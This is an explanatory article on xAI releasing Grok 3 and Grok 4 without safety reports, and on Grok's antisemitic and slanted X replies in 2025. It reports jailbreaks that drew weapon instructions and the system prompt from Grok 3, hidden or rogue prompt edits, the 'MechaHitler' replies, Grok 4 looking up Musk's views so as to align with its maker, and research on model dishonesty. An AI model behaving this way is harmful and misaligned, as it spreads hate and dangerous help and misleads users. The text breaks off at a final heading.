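# xAI's Grok releases without timely safety reports, and what the company gained or lost

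## Safety reports for AI models, and what xAI had promised

xAI is an American artificial-intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in March 2023. It makes Grok, a family of AI models that people use through a chatbot of the same name and through X, the social network that used to be Twitter. In 2025 the company released two models that ranked among the most capable of their time, Grok 3 in February and Grok 4 in July. Other leading developers usually publish a safety report when they release a model of that class. xAI published none with either, and after Grok 4 researchers at rival companies objected in public.

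The omission stood out because Musk had warned about AI for a decade and xAI had signed an international safety pledge in May 2024. It also raises the question of whether a developer that neglects safety work gains anything, such as an earlier launch, more money or more users. The answer depends largely on which part of the work it neglects.

### Inside a safety report

A safety report is a developer's published account of how it tested a model for dangers and what safeguards the model has. OpenAI calls these reports "system cards", and xAI calls them "model cards". Researchers often call them "model reports", as in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares three such reports from spring 2025.

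Most safety reports begin with a short summary of how the developer trained the model. The main section covers dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could help with serious harm such as making a biological weapon or hacking. The report then describes the safeguards that stop the model from giving harmful help, including training it to refuse, giving it standing written instructions, and filtering questions and answers. A good report also discloses known faults, such as a tendency to invent facts or a bias against some group.

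Many of the danger tests are benchmarks. The developer asks the model a fixed set of questions, say on laboratory methods in virology, scores the answers, and ideally compares the score with that of human experts. An outsider can learn very little from the score alone, so McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up a reporting checklist with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. A developer that follows it states which threat the test relates to, what result would count as worrying, how many questions there were, and who or what graded the answers. The developer also reports the exact version of the model, the human comparison, and how long staff had to interpret the results before release.

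Omitting even the items that seem minor can make a test result misleading. If a developer tests a model only after training it to refuse dangerous questions, the model scores low because it declines to answer, and the score doesn't reflect what it can do once someone gets around the refusals. For its o3 report, OpenAI changed ProtocolQA, a public test of laboratory procedure, from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. This made the test harder and more realistic, but nobody can compare the result with other scores unless OpenAI explains the change. McCaslin and colleagues complain that model reports often leave out basic details of method, so the custom that xAI broke in 2025 was already fairly loose.

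The readers of safety reports are mostly outside researchers and policymakers, who want to know what a model can do and how much of a threat it poses, as Nolan (2025) explains in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Published test results help governments avoid panicking over a harmless model or ignoring a dangerous one. Because people with bad intentions can read the reports too, McCaslin and colleagues advise developers to leave out the most sensitive details, show them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and publish that body's statement instead.

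### How a safety framework differs

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which risks it tests for, what results it accepts and what it does if a model exceeds them. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A safety report, such as a system card, covers one model at one date. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how frameworks change over time, excludes system cards for this reason.

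Suppose a company's framework requires stronger safeguards before it releases any model that could give a novice real help towards a biological weapon. The report on a particular model then gives the test result and describes the safeguards. Outsiders need both documents to check whether the company followed its own rule.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies, including xAI, had published safety frameworks by December 2025. Nine of the twelve, also including xAI, set out conditions under which they would halt a release. It is less clear how much these policies bind the companies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored all twelve against 65 criteria taken from older dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear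 power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Companies can also rewrite the policies, and Zhu found that three quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them.

California has since required both kinds of document by law. Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", as well as a "transparency report" before or together with each new frontier model. The law defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's text in AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies, allows a system card or model card to serve as the report if it includes the required information, such as summaries of the developer's catastrophic risk assessments and their results. Grok 3 and Grok 4 both came out before the law applied.

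### Not publishing, not testing, not having safeguards

People who criticise a release without a safety report often treat three complaints as one: that the company published no test results, that it ran no tests, and that the model has no safeguards. The first can be true even if the other two are false.

A developer can test a model and add safeguards without publishing the results. Nolan reports that Google and OpenAI both drew criticism in 2025 for releasing models before their system cards. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, defended the company over Grok 4. He wrote on X that it had run dangerous-capability evaluations on the model, but he gave no results. If his statement is accurate, critics were wrong to say xAI did no testing, but outsiders still could not judge the quality of the tests.

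A firm can have safeguards and hide nothing, yet still fail to test its model. For example, a small firm might train its chatbot to refuse questions about explosives, add a filter on top, and admit in its model card that it never measured whether the model could help somebody build a bomb. The firm wouldn't know whether its safeguards were strong enough, or whether the model needed them.

A model without safeguards can still be tested and have its results published. OpenAI tested a version of deep research, its tool for long research tasks, before adding protections. The company found that this version was close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and published the finding, which METR cites. This was a test version, but if a company sold such a version to the public with an equally candid report, its only failing of the three would be the lack of safeguards.

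Outsiders also learn about reports, safeguards and tests in different ways. Anyone can see on launch day that a report is missing. Anyone with an account can probe the safeguards by asking for something harmful, although a bad answer may mean that a safeguard failed rather than that none existed. Until the company publishes a report, only insiders know whether it ran tests. A missing report is therefore weak evidence that the company skipped tests, and by itself it is hardly any evidence about safeguards.

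### How neglect could pay

The most obvious gain from skipping or shortening safety tests is an earlier release, which matters if a lead over rivals lasts only months. The tests have to finish between the end of training and the launch, when a company is most impatient. McCaslin and colleagues describe developers producing reports on aggressive commercial schedules while in-house teams and outside evaluators work under intense time pressure.

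Neglecting safety work could also save money. Expert graders, human comparison groups, and controlled trials in which volunteers attempt the early steps of a dangerous task with and without the model all cost money. So do the engineers who build safeguards and the computing power that filters use on every question. These sums are probably small compared with the cost of training a leading model, so this looks like the weakest of the possible gains.

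Finally, a developer could end up with a less restricted product, which some users prefer because chatbots that refuse too much annoy them. When Grok first appeared, Fortune (2023) asked ChatGPT what it would decline to answer, and the list included questions about political bias or propaganda and conspiracy theories. A rival could use its willingness to answer such questions as a selling point. But a developer can make a chatbot more willing to discuss conspiracy theories without making it more willing to explain nerve agents.

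These gains come from different failings. A company that finishes its tests and then withholds the report saves almost no time or money, because it has already done the expensive part. At most, it avoids some embarrassment and keeps a few secrets from competitors. Skipping the tests saves weeks and staff, while only weaker safeguards make the product less restricted. A claim that xAI profited from neglecting safety therefore needs to specify whether the company withheld reports, skipped tests or weakened safeguards.

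Neglecting safety may also hurt a company. The White House argued in 2023 that red-teaming, which means trying thoroughly to make a model misbehave before release, is essential to building successful products and keeping public confidence. Stelling and colleagues cite research finding that AI companies respond to public ratings, particularly where their reputation affects hiring or their dealings with regulators.

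### xAI and Musk's idea of safety

Musk started xAI on 9 March 2023 with eleven researchers and registered it in Nevada as a public-benefit corporation, a legal form for companies that pursue a public purpose alongside profit. The company had dropped that status by May 2024. Nolan recounts that Musk had been calling AI a threat to human existence since 2014 and had campaigned for stricter regulation. DW reported in *Musk to integrate xAI startup with social media platform X* (2023) that he also signed the 2023 appeal for a six-month halt to AI development at around the same time as he founded xAI.

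A theory lay behind the apparent contradiction. When Musk presented xAI to the public in July 2023, its stated aim was to build a "maximally truth-seeking" AI. He argued that a politically correct AI would be "incredibly dangerous", and gave the example of HAL 9000, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. On this view, some of the restrictions that other developers put on their models are themselves hazards, and loosening them counts as safety work. But the theory is about honesty, and it doesn't obviously address what to do when a user wants accurate instructions for making a weapon.

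The first Grok followed in November 2023. xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) advertised a chatbot with "a rebellious streak", live access to posts on X, and answers to "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject. It reported scores in mathematics, general knowledge and coding, as well as a passing grade of C on a Hungarian school-leaving exam in mathematics. It included no results from safety tests, and readers could not tell whether xAI had run any. The company promised to "work towards developing reliable safeguards against catastrophic forms of malicious use", but set no date.

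In March 2025 xAI bought the company that owns the social network X, and in February 2026 Musk's rocket company SpaceX took over xAI. The business became SpaceXAI that July. In October 2026, after President Trump had pressed for "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", Musk agreed to rename it SpaceXSI, short for SpaceX Super Intelligence (Reuters, *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*, 2026; Chu, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, 2026). Grok 3 and Grok 4 came out under the xAI name.

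### What xAI signed and what it did not

In July 2023, the month xAI made its public debut, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nolan writes that xAI did not publicly agree to the commitments.

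The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is the more specific of the two pledges on safety reports. Its sixth commitment is that companies publish reports "for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should include the safety evaluations, important limitations, effects on society such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. The commitment covers only models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4. But a signatory that released such a model without publishing a report would clearly have broken the commitment.

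xAI's own pledge came at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, where it was one of 16 companies to agree to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) carries a statement from Hendrycks, as xAI's safety adviser, who called the commitments voluntary and hoped that they would lay the ground for regulation. The document, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, likewise speaks of "voluntary commitments". It contains no penalties.

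Separate clauses cover testing, safeguards and publication. On testing, clause I commits the companies to "assess the risks posed by their frontier models or systems", including before they deploy them. On safeguards, clause III commits them to "articulate how risk mitigations will be identified and implemented", and clause IV commits them, in extreme cases, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". On publication, clause VII commits them to "public transparency on the implementation of the above", and the preamble commits them to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use".

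The publication clause has an exception for information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society, though companies should still share such details with trusted parties such as their home governments. The clause sets no deadline or format. Companies had to assess a model before releasing it, but they did not have to publish the results the same day. A report published some weeks after release would probably not breach the Seoul commitments, but releasing a frontier model with no public account of its risks would be hard to reconcile with them.

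The companies did set a deadline for one Seoul promise, that each would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. xAI met the deadline with a draft.

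## Grok 3: a leading model and a draft safety policy, February to June 2025

xAI dated the draft 10 February 2025, the day the Seoul promise fell due, and launched Grok 3 one week later. The launch took place late on Monday 17 February, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025), but the written announcement carries the date 19 February, which is why accounts differ. Paying subscribers to X got the model first. In April xAI added programming access (an API), which lets other companies build Grok 3 into their own products.

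xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) announced the model with scores in mathematics, science, coding, and image and video understanding, and a first place on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. It included no safety test results. Only one sentence, near the end, mentions safety. It refers to the company's new risk framework and its interest in "scalable oversight and adversarial robustness", meaning ways to supervise models whose work is hard for people to check, and to make models harder to trick.

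xAI did have time to run other tests. The announcement includes Grok 3's score on a mathematics exam that had only come out on 12 February. Two days before that exam appeared, xAI had named several danger tests in its draft, and some of them are plain multiple-choice questionnaires that probably take no more work to run. Leaving those out would have saved a few days at most. Hiring experts to attack the model's safeguards takes longer, so any real saving of time would have come from skipping that.

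xAI released the API in April without a safety report, and none for Grok 3 seems to have appeared since. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 kinds of disclosure about their flagship models. It assessed xAI on Grok 3 (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025). xAI got 14 points, tied for last with the image-generator company Midjourney, and the average was about 40.

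That score is better evidence of general secrecy than of neglected safety, because many of the 100 items concern things like training data, water use and customer numbers. xAI also submitted no report to the index, so the researchers had to collect the information themselves. But they had to do the same for Anthropic, which still finished in the middle group.

### What outsiders found

In the first outside tests, reported within days, the security company Adversa AI found Grok 3 extremely vulnerable to "simple jailbreaks", prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Victor Tangermann reported in Futurism that the testers could get instructions for building a bomb and disposing of bodies. They also got the model to reveal its full system prompt, the instructions the operator places before every conversation.

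A more alarming report followed in early March. The OECD's *Grok 3 AI Sparks Chemical Weapons and Censorship Controversy* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, includes a French news site's story that Grok 3 had produced hundreds of pages of instructions for making chemical weapons, along with a list of suppliers. It takes a specialist to tell whether such instructions would work or add anything to what a chemistry student could find in a library.

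Both reports suggest that Grok 3's safeguards were weak. They provide much less evidence about how much the model could actually help an attacker, which a dangerous-capability evaluation is meant to measure. xAI was in the best position to run such an evaluation and publish the result.

### A policy for models that did not exist yet

xAI met its Seoul deadline with a draft framework that did not apply to Grok 3, the model it was about to release. The company wrote that it expected to apply the policy to "future models not currently in development", and nine days later it described Grok 3 as "still in training". It was less clear whether the policy would cover Grok 4, since in February xAI was only "preparing to train even larger models".

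The eight-page draft covers the risks that people use Grok for mass violence and that humans lose control of an AI system. On mass violence, xAI focused on attacks that could kill more than a hundred people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It planned to run every future model through existing tests before release and keep the scores below certain limits. The draft didn't set those limits, and instead had "X%" with an example in brackets.

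| Test | Subject | Example limit | Score given for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Practical laboratory skills in virology | 15% | 22.1% for expert virologists, 35.4% for the best model in January 2025 |
| WMDP-Bio | Hazardous knowledge in biology | 65% | 82.2% for GPT-4 |
| ProtocolQA | Repairing laboratory procedures | 50% | 79% for human experts |
| BioLP-bench | Finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure | 20% | 38.4% for the average expert |
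| Cybench | Hacking challenges | 30% | 35% for the best model in 2024 |
| WMDP-Cyber | Hazardous knowledge in cybersecurity | 50% | 55.3% for GPT-4 |
| MASK | Lying under pressure | under 50% | none |

The example limits on dangerous knowledge look strict. GPT-4, released in 2023, would have exceeded both WMDP limits, and the best models at the time were already over the limits for virology and hacking. A leading model without safeguards would have failed, so the limits only make sense as scores for a model with its safeguards on. This matches xAI's statement that it would count safeguards as adequate only if the scores stayed within the limits.

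This is an odd way to use such tests. Developers normally use them to measure how much a model could help an attacker, and add protection if the score is high. Under xAI's scheme, a model could pass by refusing to answer, even if an attacker could get around its refusals. xAI promised to let internal and outside teams attack the safeguards, but it set no standard that a model had to meet in those attacks. Adversa's results from launch week suggest that this was where a standard was needed.

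The honesty test in the last row comes from *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). Testers first put a model in a situation that rewards a false statement, such as writing a press release for a client with something to hide. They then ask it about the same fact several times in a neutral way, to establish what it treats as true. The MASK dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model contradicts its own neutral answer. Dodging the question doesn't count as a lie. Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, co-wrote the paper.

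Grok 2, xAI's previous model, had a dishonesty rate of 63%, the highest of the ten models whose rates the paper lists. Eight of the ten were below 50%, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate, 26.6%. The example limit would have required xAI to improve on Grok 2, but only to a level that most of its competitors had already reached.

Even these numbers were not binding, because xAI put off choosing the tests and setting the limits for malicious use to a later version. It could also still release a model that exceeded a limit if it judged that the benefits outweighed the risks, for instance if a model good at hacking would help defenders more than attackers. xAI offered to share test results with "relevant audiences" after major releases, but these did not have to include the public. So even if the draft had covered Grok 3, xAI could have followed it without publishing a safety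 report.

The draft is firmer on emergencies. If xAI learned of an imminent catastrophe involving its systems, it would notify the authorities, cut off the accounts involved and, if necessary, temporarily shut the system down. Employees could report breaches of the policy anonymously.

On 20 February, three days after the launch, xAI issued a revised draft that kept the same example limits but widened the exceptions for dangerous requests. The first version let Grok answer these requests only from vetted users, such as safety auditors. The second also let it answer anyone if the information was "already readily and easily available", for example through an internet search. There is a sensible case for this, since refusing to repeat an encyclopedia article protects no one, but the exception doesn't address a chatbot's ability to collect and explain scattered facts that are each easy to find.

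The draft was poorly received. The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that checks whether AI companies keep their promises, named xAI as one of the ten Seoul signatories, out of sixteen, that had not fully kept the pledge. In March METR listed twelve published frameworks, and xAI's was the only one marked as a draft. A later account, Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes the draft as mostly placeholders.

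That criticism is fair about the limits but a little harsh on the rest. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague at every company it examined, including OpenAI and Microsoft, and its highest grade was Anthropic's B-. xAI had at least named public tests and suggested figures that an outsider could check, though it hadn't agreed to be bound by them.

### The missed deadline

xAI had promised an updated version within three months, which meant by 10 May 2025. The date passed without one. The Midas Project noticed, and Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, reported it on 13 May. The headline is slightly misleading, since what xAI had promised was a safety framework, while a safety report on Grok 3 was something it had never announced. The revised draft repeated the three-month promise, so a generous reader could move the deadline to 20 May, but xAI missed that date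 as well. The finished framework is from 20 August, 102 days after the original deadline, and Grok 4 had come out in the meantime.

xAI signed the pledge at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, produced the draft almost nine months later, when the Paris summit was due, and then took another six months to replace the placeholders. Wiggers also wrote, incorrectly, that xAI published the draft "in February at the AI Seoul Summit", and 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy* repeated the line. Placing the draft at the Seoul summit makes it look like a quick first attempt. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) misdates the summit to February 2024.

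Other developers were revising finished policies in the same months. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) dates the second version of OpenAI's framework to 15 April and version 2.2 of Anthropic's to 14 May. OpenAI's revision loosened its policy in one respect by dropping persuasion, a model's ability to manipulate people, from the risks the company would assess before release.

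### What rivals published that spring

Google came closest to repeating what xAI had done. In late March it released Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most capable model, without a safety report. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". A week later, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) found that Google had still not published any. Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, about three weeks after the model's release, and left the dangerous-capability results for a separate report.

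Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro "meager". He said Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have decided to withhold the results until the model left preview. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that Google denied breaking its commitments. It adds that Meta's card for Llama 4, released the same month, was about as short and drew similar criticism.

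OpenAI's record was mixed. It published the system card for deep research weeks after the product. On 14 April it released GPT-4.1 without a card and said that none would follow, because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". The claim had some merit, since OpenAI's own reasoning models beat GPT-4.1 on many tests. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, objected in TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) that the model still improved on its predecessors, and that more capable models can carry more risk. By the time GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT in May, some safety scores were public, including a weak result on a jailbreak test that VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* describes. OpenAI promptly published a full report for o3 and o4-mini, the stronger models it released two days after GPT-4.1.

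*Google breaks its promises*, a late-March issue of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, contrasts Google with Anthropic, OpenAI and "even Meta", which generally published a system card with a new model.

xAI's failure to publish a safety report for Grok 3 was a more serious lapse than its rivals' late or thin reports. Delays of several weeks were common that spring, but Google and OpenAI eventually published something on every model they presented as their best. OpenAI had justified not publishing a report for GPT-4.1 by saying it was not a frontier model. xAI could not say the same of Grok 3, which it had introduced as "our most advanced model yet" and for which it had claimed leading scores.

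Google published safety information for Gemini 2.5 Pro late and xAI published none for Grok 3, yet Google seems to have drawn more of the criticism in the press. Transformer called Gemini 2.5 Pro the "most significant model release I can think of" without safety information, five weeks after Grok 3 had come out with none. Nolan and Kahn, who listed OpenAI's and Meta's lapses alongside Google's, didn't mention xAI either. One likely reason is that these critics measured companies against the White House commitments of 2023, which Google had signed and xAI had not. They may also have expected little of a company that had released its first Grok without safety results.

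## The antisemitic outputs of May and July 2025 and what caused them

Grok 3 drew far more attention for what it wrote on X than for its missing safety report. X users can question the chatbot publicly by writing "@grok" in a post, and a bot account replies in the same thread. In February, May and July 2025, xAI had to explain biased or hateful answers from Grok, and each time it blamed a change to the chatbot's instructions. The worst episode came on 8 July, when the bot praised Hitler, the day before xAI launched Grok 4.

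### How the bot builds a reply

When someone tags the bot, xAI's software sends the model a long text containing the system prompt, the posts in the thread, and often search results from the web and X. The model uses all of this to write a reply, often under 450 characters, which the bot then posts.

The thread matters because many requests make no sense without it. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, gives "is this accurate?" as a typical question. Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, in *Grok in the Wild*, counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last week of August 2025, and found that it answered about 62% of requests over three months. Half of the replies in their sample had 20 views or fewer after two days, but notorious replies spread through screenshots.

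A change to any of the inputs, or to the model itself, changes the reply. Changing the model takes longest because it requires further training. On 21 June 2025 Musk asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train Grok on. Czopek found that the suggestions included falsehoods, such as a claim that COVID-19 vaccines had killed millions of people.

Changing the system prompt takes minutes. The New York Times measured the effect by asking Grok the same 41 political questions under prompts that xAI had used on different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes the results. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics under the 16 May prompt but named the left under the 6 July prompt. By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved the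 answers to the right on more than half of the questions, but those on abortion and discrimination still leaned left, so a prompt evidently can't override everything a model has learned in training.

The thread can have as strong an effect, because each reply becomes part of the input for the next one. *No, Grok, No*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces an exchange from early July in which Grok first told a user that Hollywood films were full of ideological bias. Another user asked whether a particular group was responsible, and Grok named Jewish executives. When asked for the group's motive, Grok gave one. Each question presupposed the previous answer, and Grok replied without questioning it.

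Search results can also distort an answer. That same month Grok told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. thezvi complained that Grok spoke with great confidence simply because it had found a source. A system prompt can reduce this risk by telling the model to treat posts and web pages with caution. A user quoted by thezvi said xAI removed such lines from Grok's prompt about two days before the Hitler replies.

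### February: an instruction to ignore critics of Musk and Trump

By 23 February, six days after Grok 3's launch, users had asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and then asked to see its reasoning. Grok had an instruction to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI did not say when it added the instruction, but if it did so at or after Grok 3's launch, the instruction was active for less than a week.

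Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder and engineer, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". He wrote that the employee had thought the change would help, that Musk had no part in it, and that xAI had reversed it as soon as users pointed it out. He added in another, since-deleted post that the employee had not asked anyone at the company for confirmation.

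The reversal may not have restored the old answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) cites tests from April in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as leading sources of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected that xAI was also steering the model by other means, such as extra training. New search results could also have changed the answers, so the tests don't prove this.

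In this episode, one employee was able to rewrite the instructions of a product with millions of users, and xAI learned of the change from the public. Nothing in the episode was antisemitic, but the weakness it revealed mattered later.

### May: "white genocide" and the Holocaust

On 14 May the bot began bringing up the far-right conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. One user asked about a baseball pitcher's pay and another about a picture of a dog, and both got a discussion of murdered white farmers. Grok often called the claim debated or complex. When users complained that its replies were off topic, it apologised but sometimes returned to South Africa in the same reply.

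Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within a few hours and many were deleted. xAI took more than a day to comment. It then said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, directing it to give "a specific response on a political topic". The change had bypassed the company's normal code review.

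xAI restored the earlier prompt and promised three further measures. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could review every change. It would stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team would monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

xAI did not publish the wording of the rogue instruction at the time. Users got Grok to recite what it presented as its temporary prompt, which included an order to be sceptical of mainstream narratives. That is weak evidence, because a chatbot can repeat text it has been given but can also invent it.

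On 15 May Grok also wrote that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust, because numbers "can be manipulated for political narratives", though it called the scale of the tragedy undeniable. Czopek describes the reply as unfounded Holocaust denialism. By 21 May Grok was using mainstream academic sources to answer such questions.

The Decoder suggested that the instruction to distrust mainstream accounts had affected Grok's output on the Holocaust as well as on South Africa. This is plausible, since a model applies a general instruction to whatever subject comes up. But xAI had not confirmed any link by 19 May, and the Holocaust reply came a day after the prompt change, when Grok had apparently stopped bringing up South Africa. Either some of the bad instruction was still in place or the reply had another cause.

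### July: sixteen hours

Musk spent much of June complaining that Grok was "parroting legacy media". On 4 July he announced that xAI had improved it "significantly". That weekend xAI added two lines to Grok's published prompt, telling it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated". On the morning of 8 July, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* that users had already noticed a shift to the right.

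Within hours, Grok was commenting on the surname of a troll account, Cindy Steinberg, that had mocked the children who died in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas. It wrote that people with such names kept turning up in "anti-white" activism, using a catchphrase from an antisemitic meme. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it named Adolf Hitler. Asked why, it recommended rounding people up, stripping them of their rights and sending them to camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler" and wrote violent sexual fantasies about a real person, the policy researcher Will Stancil.

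Users were working hard to get such answers, and thezvi warns that posts to the bot can contain hidden instructions that don't appear in a screenshot. Nor were all of the bot's answers extreme, since it still told some people that Trump had damaged the National Weather Service. But the question about historical figures needed no trick, and some of the Nazi references came without prompting, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

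xAI stopped the bot from posting text that evening, while the private Grok tab, where people chat with it one to one, kept working. Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, reports that the public bot came back on Saturday 12 July, along with an apology and a technical explanation.

xAI traced the fault to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July that mistakenly restored a set of old instructions. It said the update affected "a code path upstream of the @grok bot", meaning software that prepares material before the bot replies, and was independent of the language model. The instructions stayed active for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on 8 July. This fits the public record, because the bot posted disavowals of its earlier posts at around that time.

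To find the harmful lines, xAI ran what engineers call ablations, in which they remove parts of a system to see which removal makes the fault disappear. It identified three instructions:

- Grok should "tell it like it is" and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct.
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response.
- It should reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging, without repeating what the post had already said.

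xAI said these lines had led Grok to set aside its "core values" in order to be engaging. They had also made it reinforce whatever a user had already brought up, including hate speech earlier in the thread. The second instruction did particular damage, since it put matching the thread ahead of refusing a vile request. As a repair, xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and said it would publish the new prompt.

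### How far the explanation goes

The account is specific and fits how these systems work. An instruction to copy the tone of a thread is dangerous when the bot is replying to a neo-Nazi's post, even though it is harmless under a post about gardening. The account is also supported by the reports thezvi had seen, in which only the public bot went wrong and not the private tab. That points to something in the public bot's instructions or threads.

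However, it covers only the 16 hours. In thezvi's timeline, the exchange about Jewish executives came before the Hitler replies, during the first days after Musk's announcement. If that order is right, Grok was repeating antisemitic claims before the faulty update, and that weekend's published changes, or some change to the model, must have been part of the cause.

The lines xAI blamed in July had also never appeared in the prompts it had been publishing since May, when it promised that the public could review every change. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, notes that xAI updated its public collection by hand and argues that it should update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

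Musk's remarks did not all match the company's account. His statement on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" could fit it. But on 12 July, the day of the apology, he blamed the model, which xAI had just said was not the cause. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) quotes his post, in which he wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that "there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

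The most important objection came from the software developer Ian Bicking, whom the programmer Willison (2025) quotes in *Grok 4*. Bicking thought it credulous to blame a prompt update, because small prompt changes don't push other companies' models into Nazism or fantasies of rape. He argued that even if the update did set off the behaviour, this suggested that xAI took a much looser approach to safety than other companies. thezvi agreed, and was very confident that adding the published "politically incorrect" line to the prompt of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would have caused nothing similar.

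Neither thezvi nor Bicking reported giving another model the three blamed instructions and the same threads, a test anyone could run. thezvi was also judging a milder line than the ones xAI later named, and those lines would probably have more effect on any model. Bicking's claim is too strong as a general rule, since other chatbots sometimes write antisemitic material on request.

If the prompt alone wasn't enough, the most likely additional cause is fine-tuning, which is extra training on a smaller set of examples. thezvi treated fine-tuning as the default explanation and thought a side effect called emergent misalignment might have contributed. Researchers had found that a model trained to give harmful answers in one narrow area, such as writing insecure code, can start behaving badly in unrelated areas. Clumsy training against "woke" answers might have a similar effect. This is a guess,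 because xAI has not said what it trained the model on that summer.

The old instructions probably triggered the worst replies, but xAI had also left the model unusually easy to trigger. Bicking's second point therefore holds even if xAI's account is accurate. A well-protected model should refuse to recommend camps even when its instructions tell it to match the tone of the conversation.

### Grok 4's separate faults

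The bot that praised Hitler ran on Grok 3. Grok 4, which xAI launched on the evening of 9 July, had two other embarrassing faults, both caused by search.

Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet. It found viral jokes about the older model's failure the day before and took its answer, "MechaHitler", from them.

The other fault was that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering. xAI said the model reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI and that xAI had made it, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said in order to "align itself with the company". By this account, Grok 4 could have done so without being told to defer to Musk, but users still had good reason to find the behavior alarming in a product sold as "maximally truth-seeking".

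xAI described both faults on 15 July, the day after the Pentagon had announced a contract with the company, and repaired them through the prompt. Willison (2025), in *xAI*, reproduces the changes. One new line said that responses must come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". Another told the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity, and to avoid searching when someone asked about it. These repairs addressed two particular questions. They left Grok 4 just as ready to repeat other things it found online.

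### How Grok compared with other models

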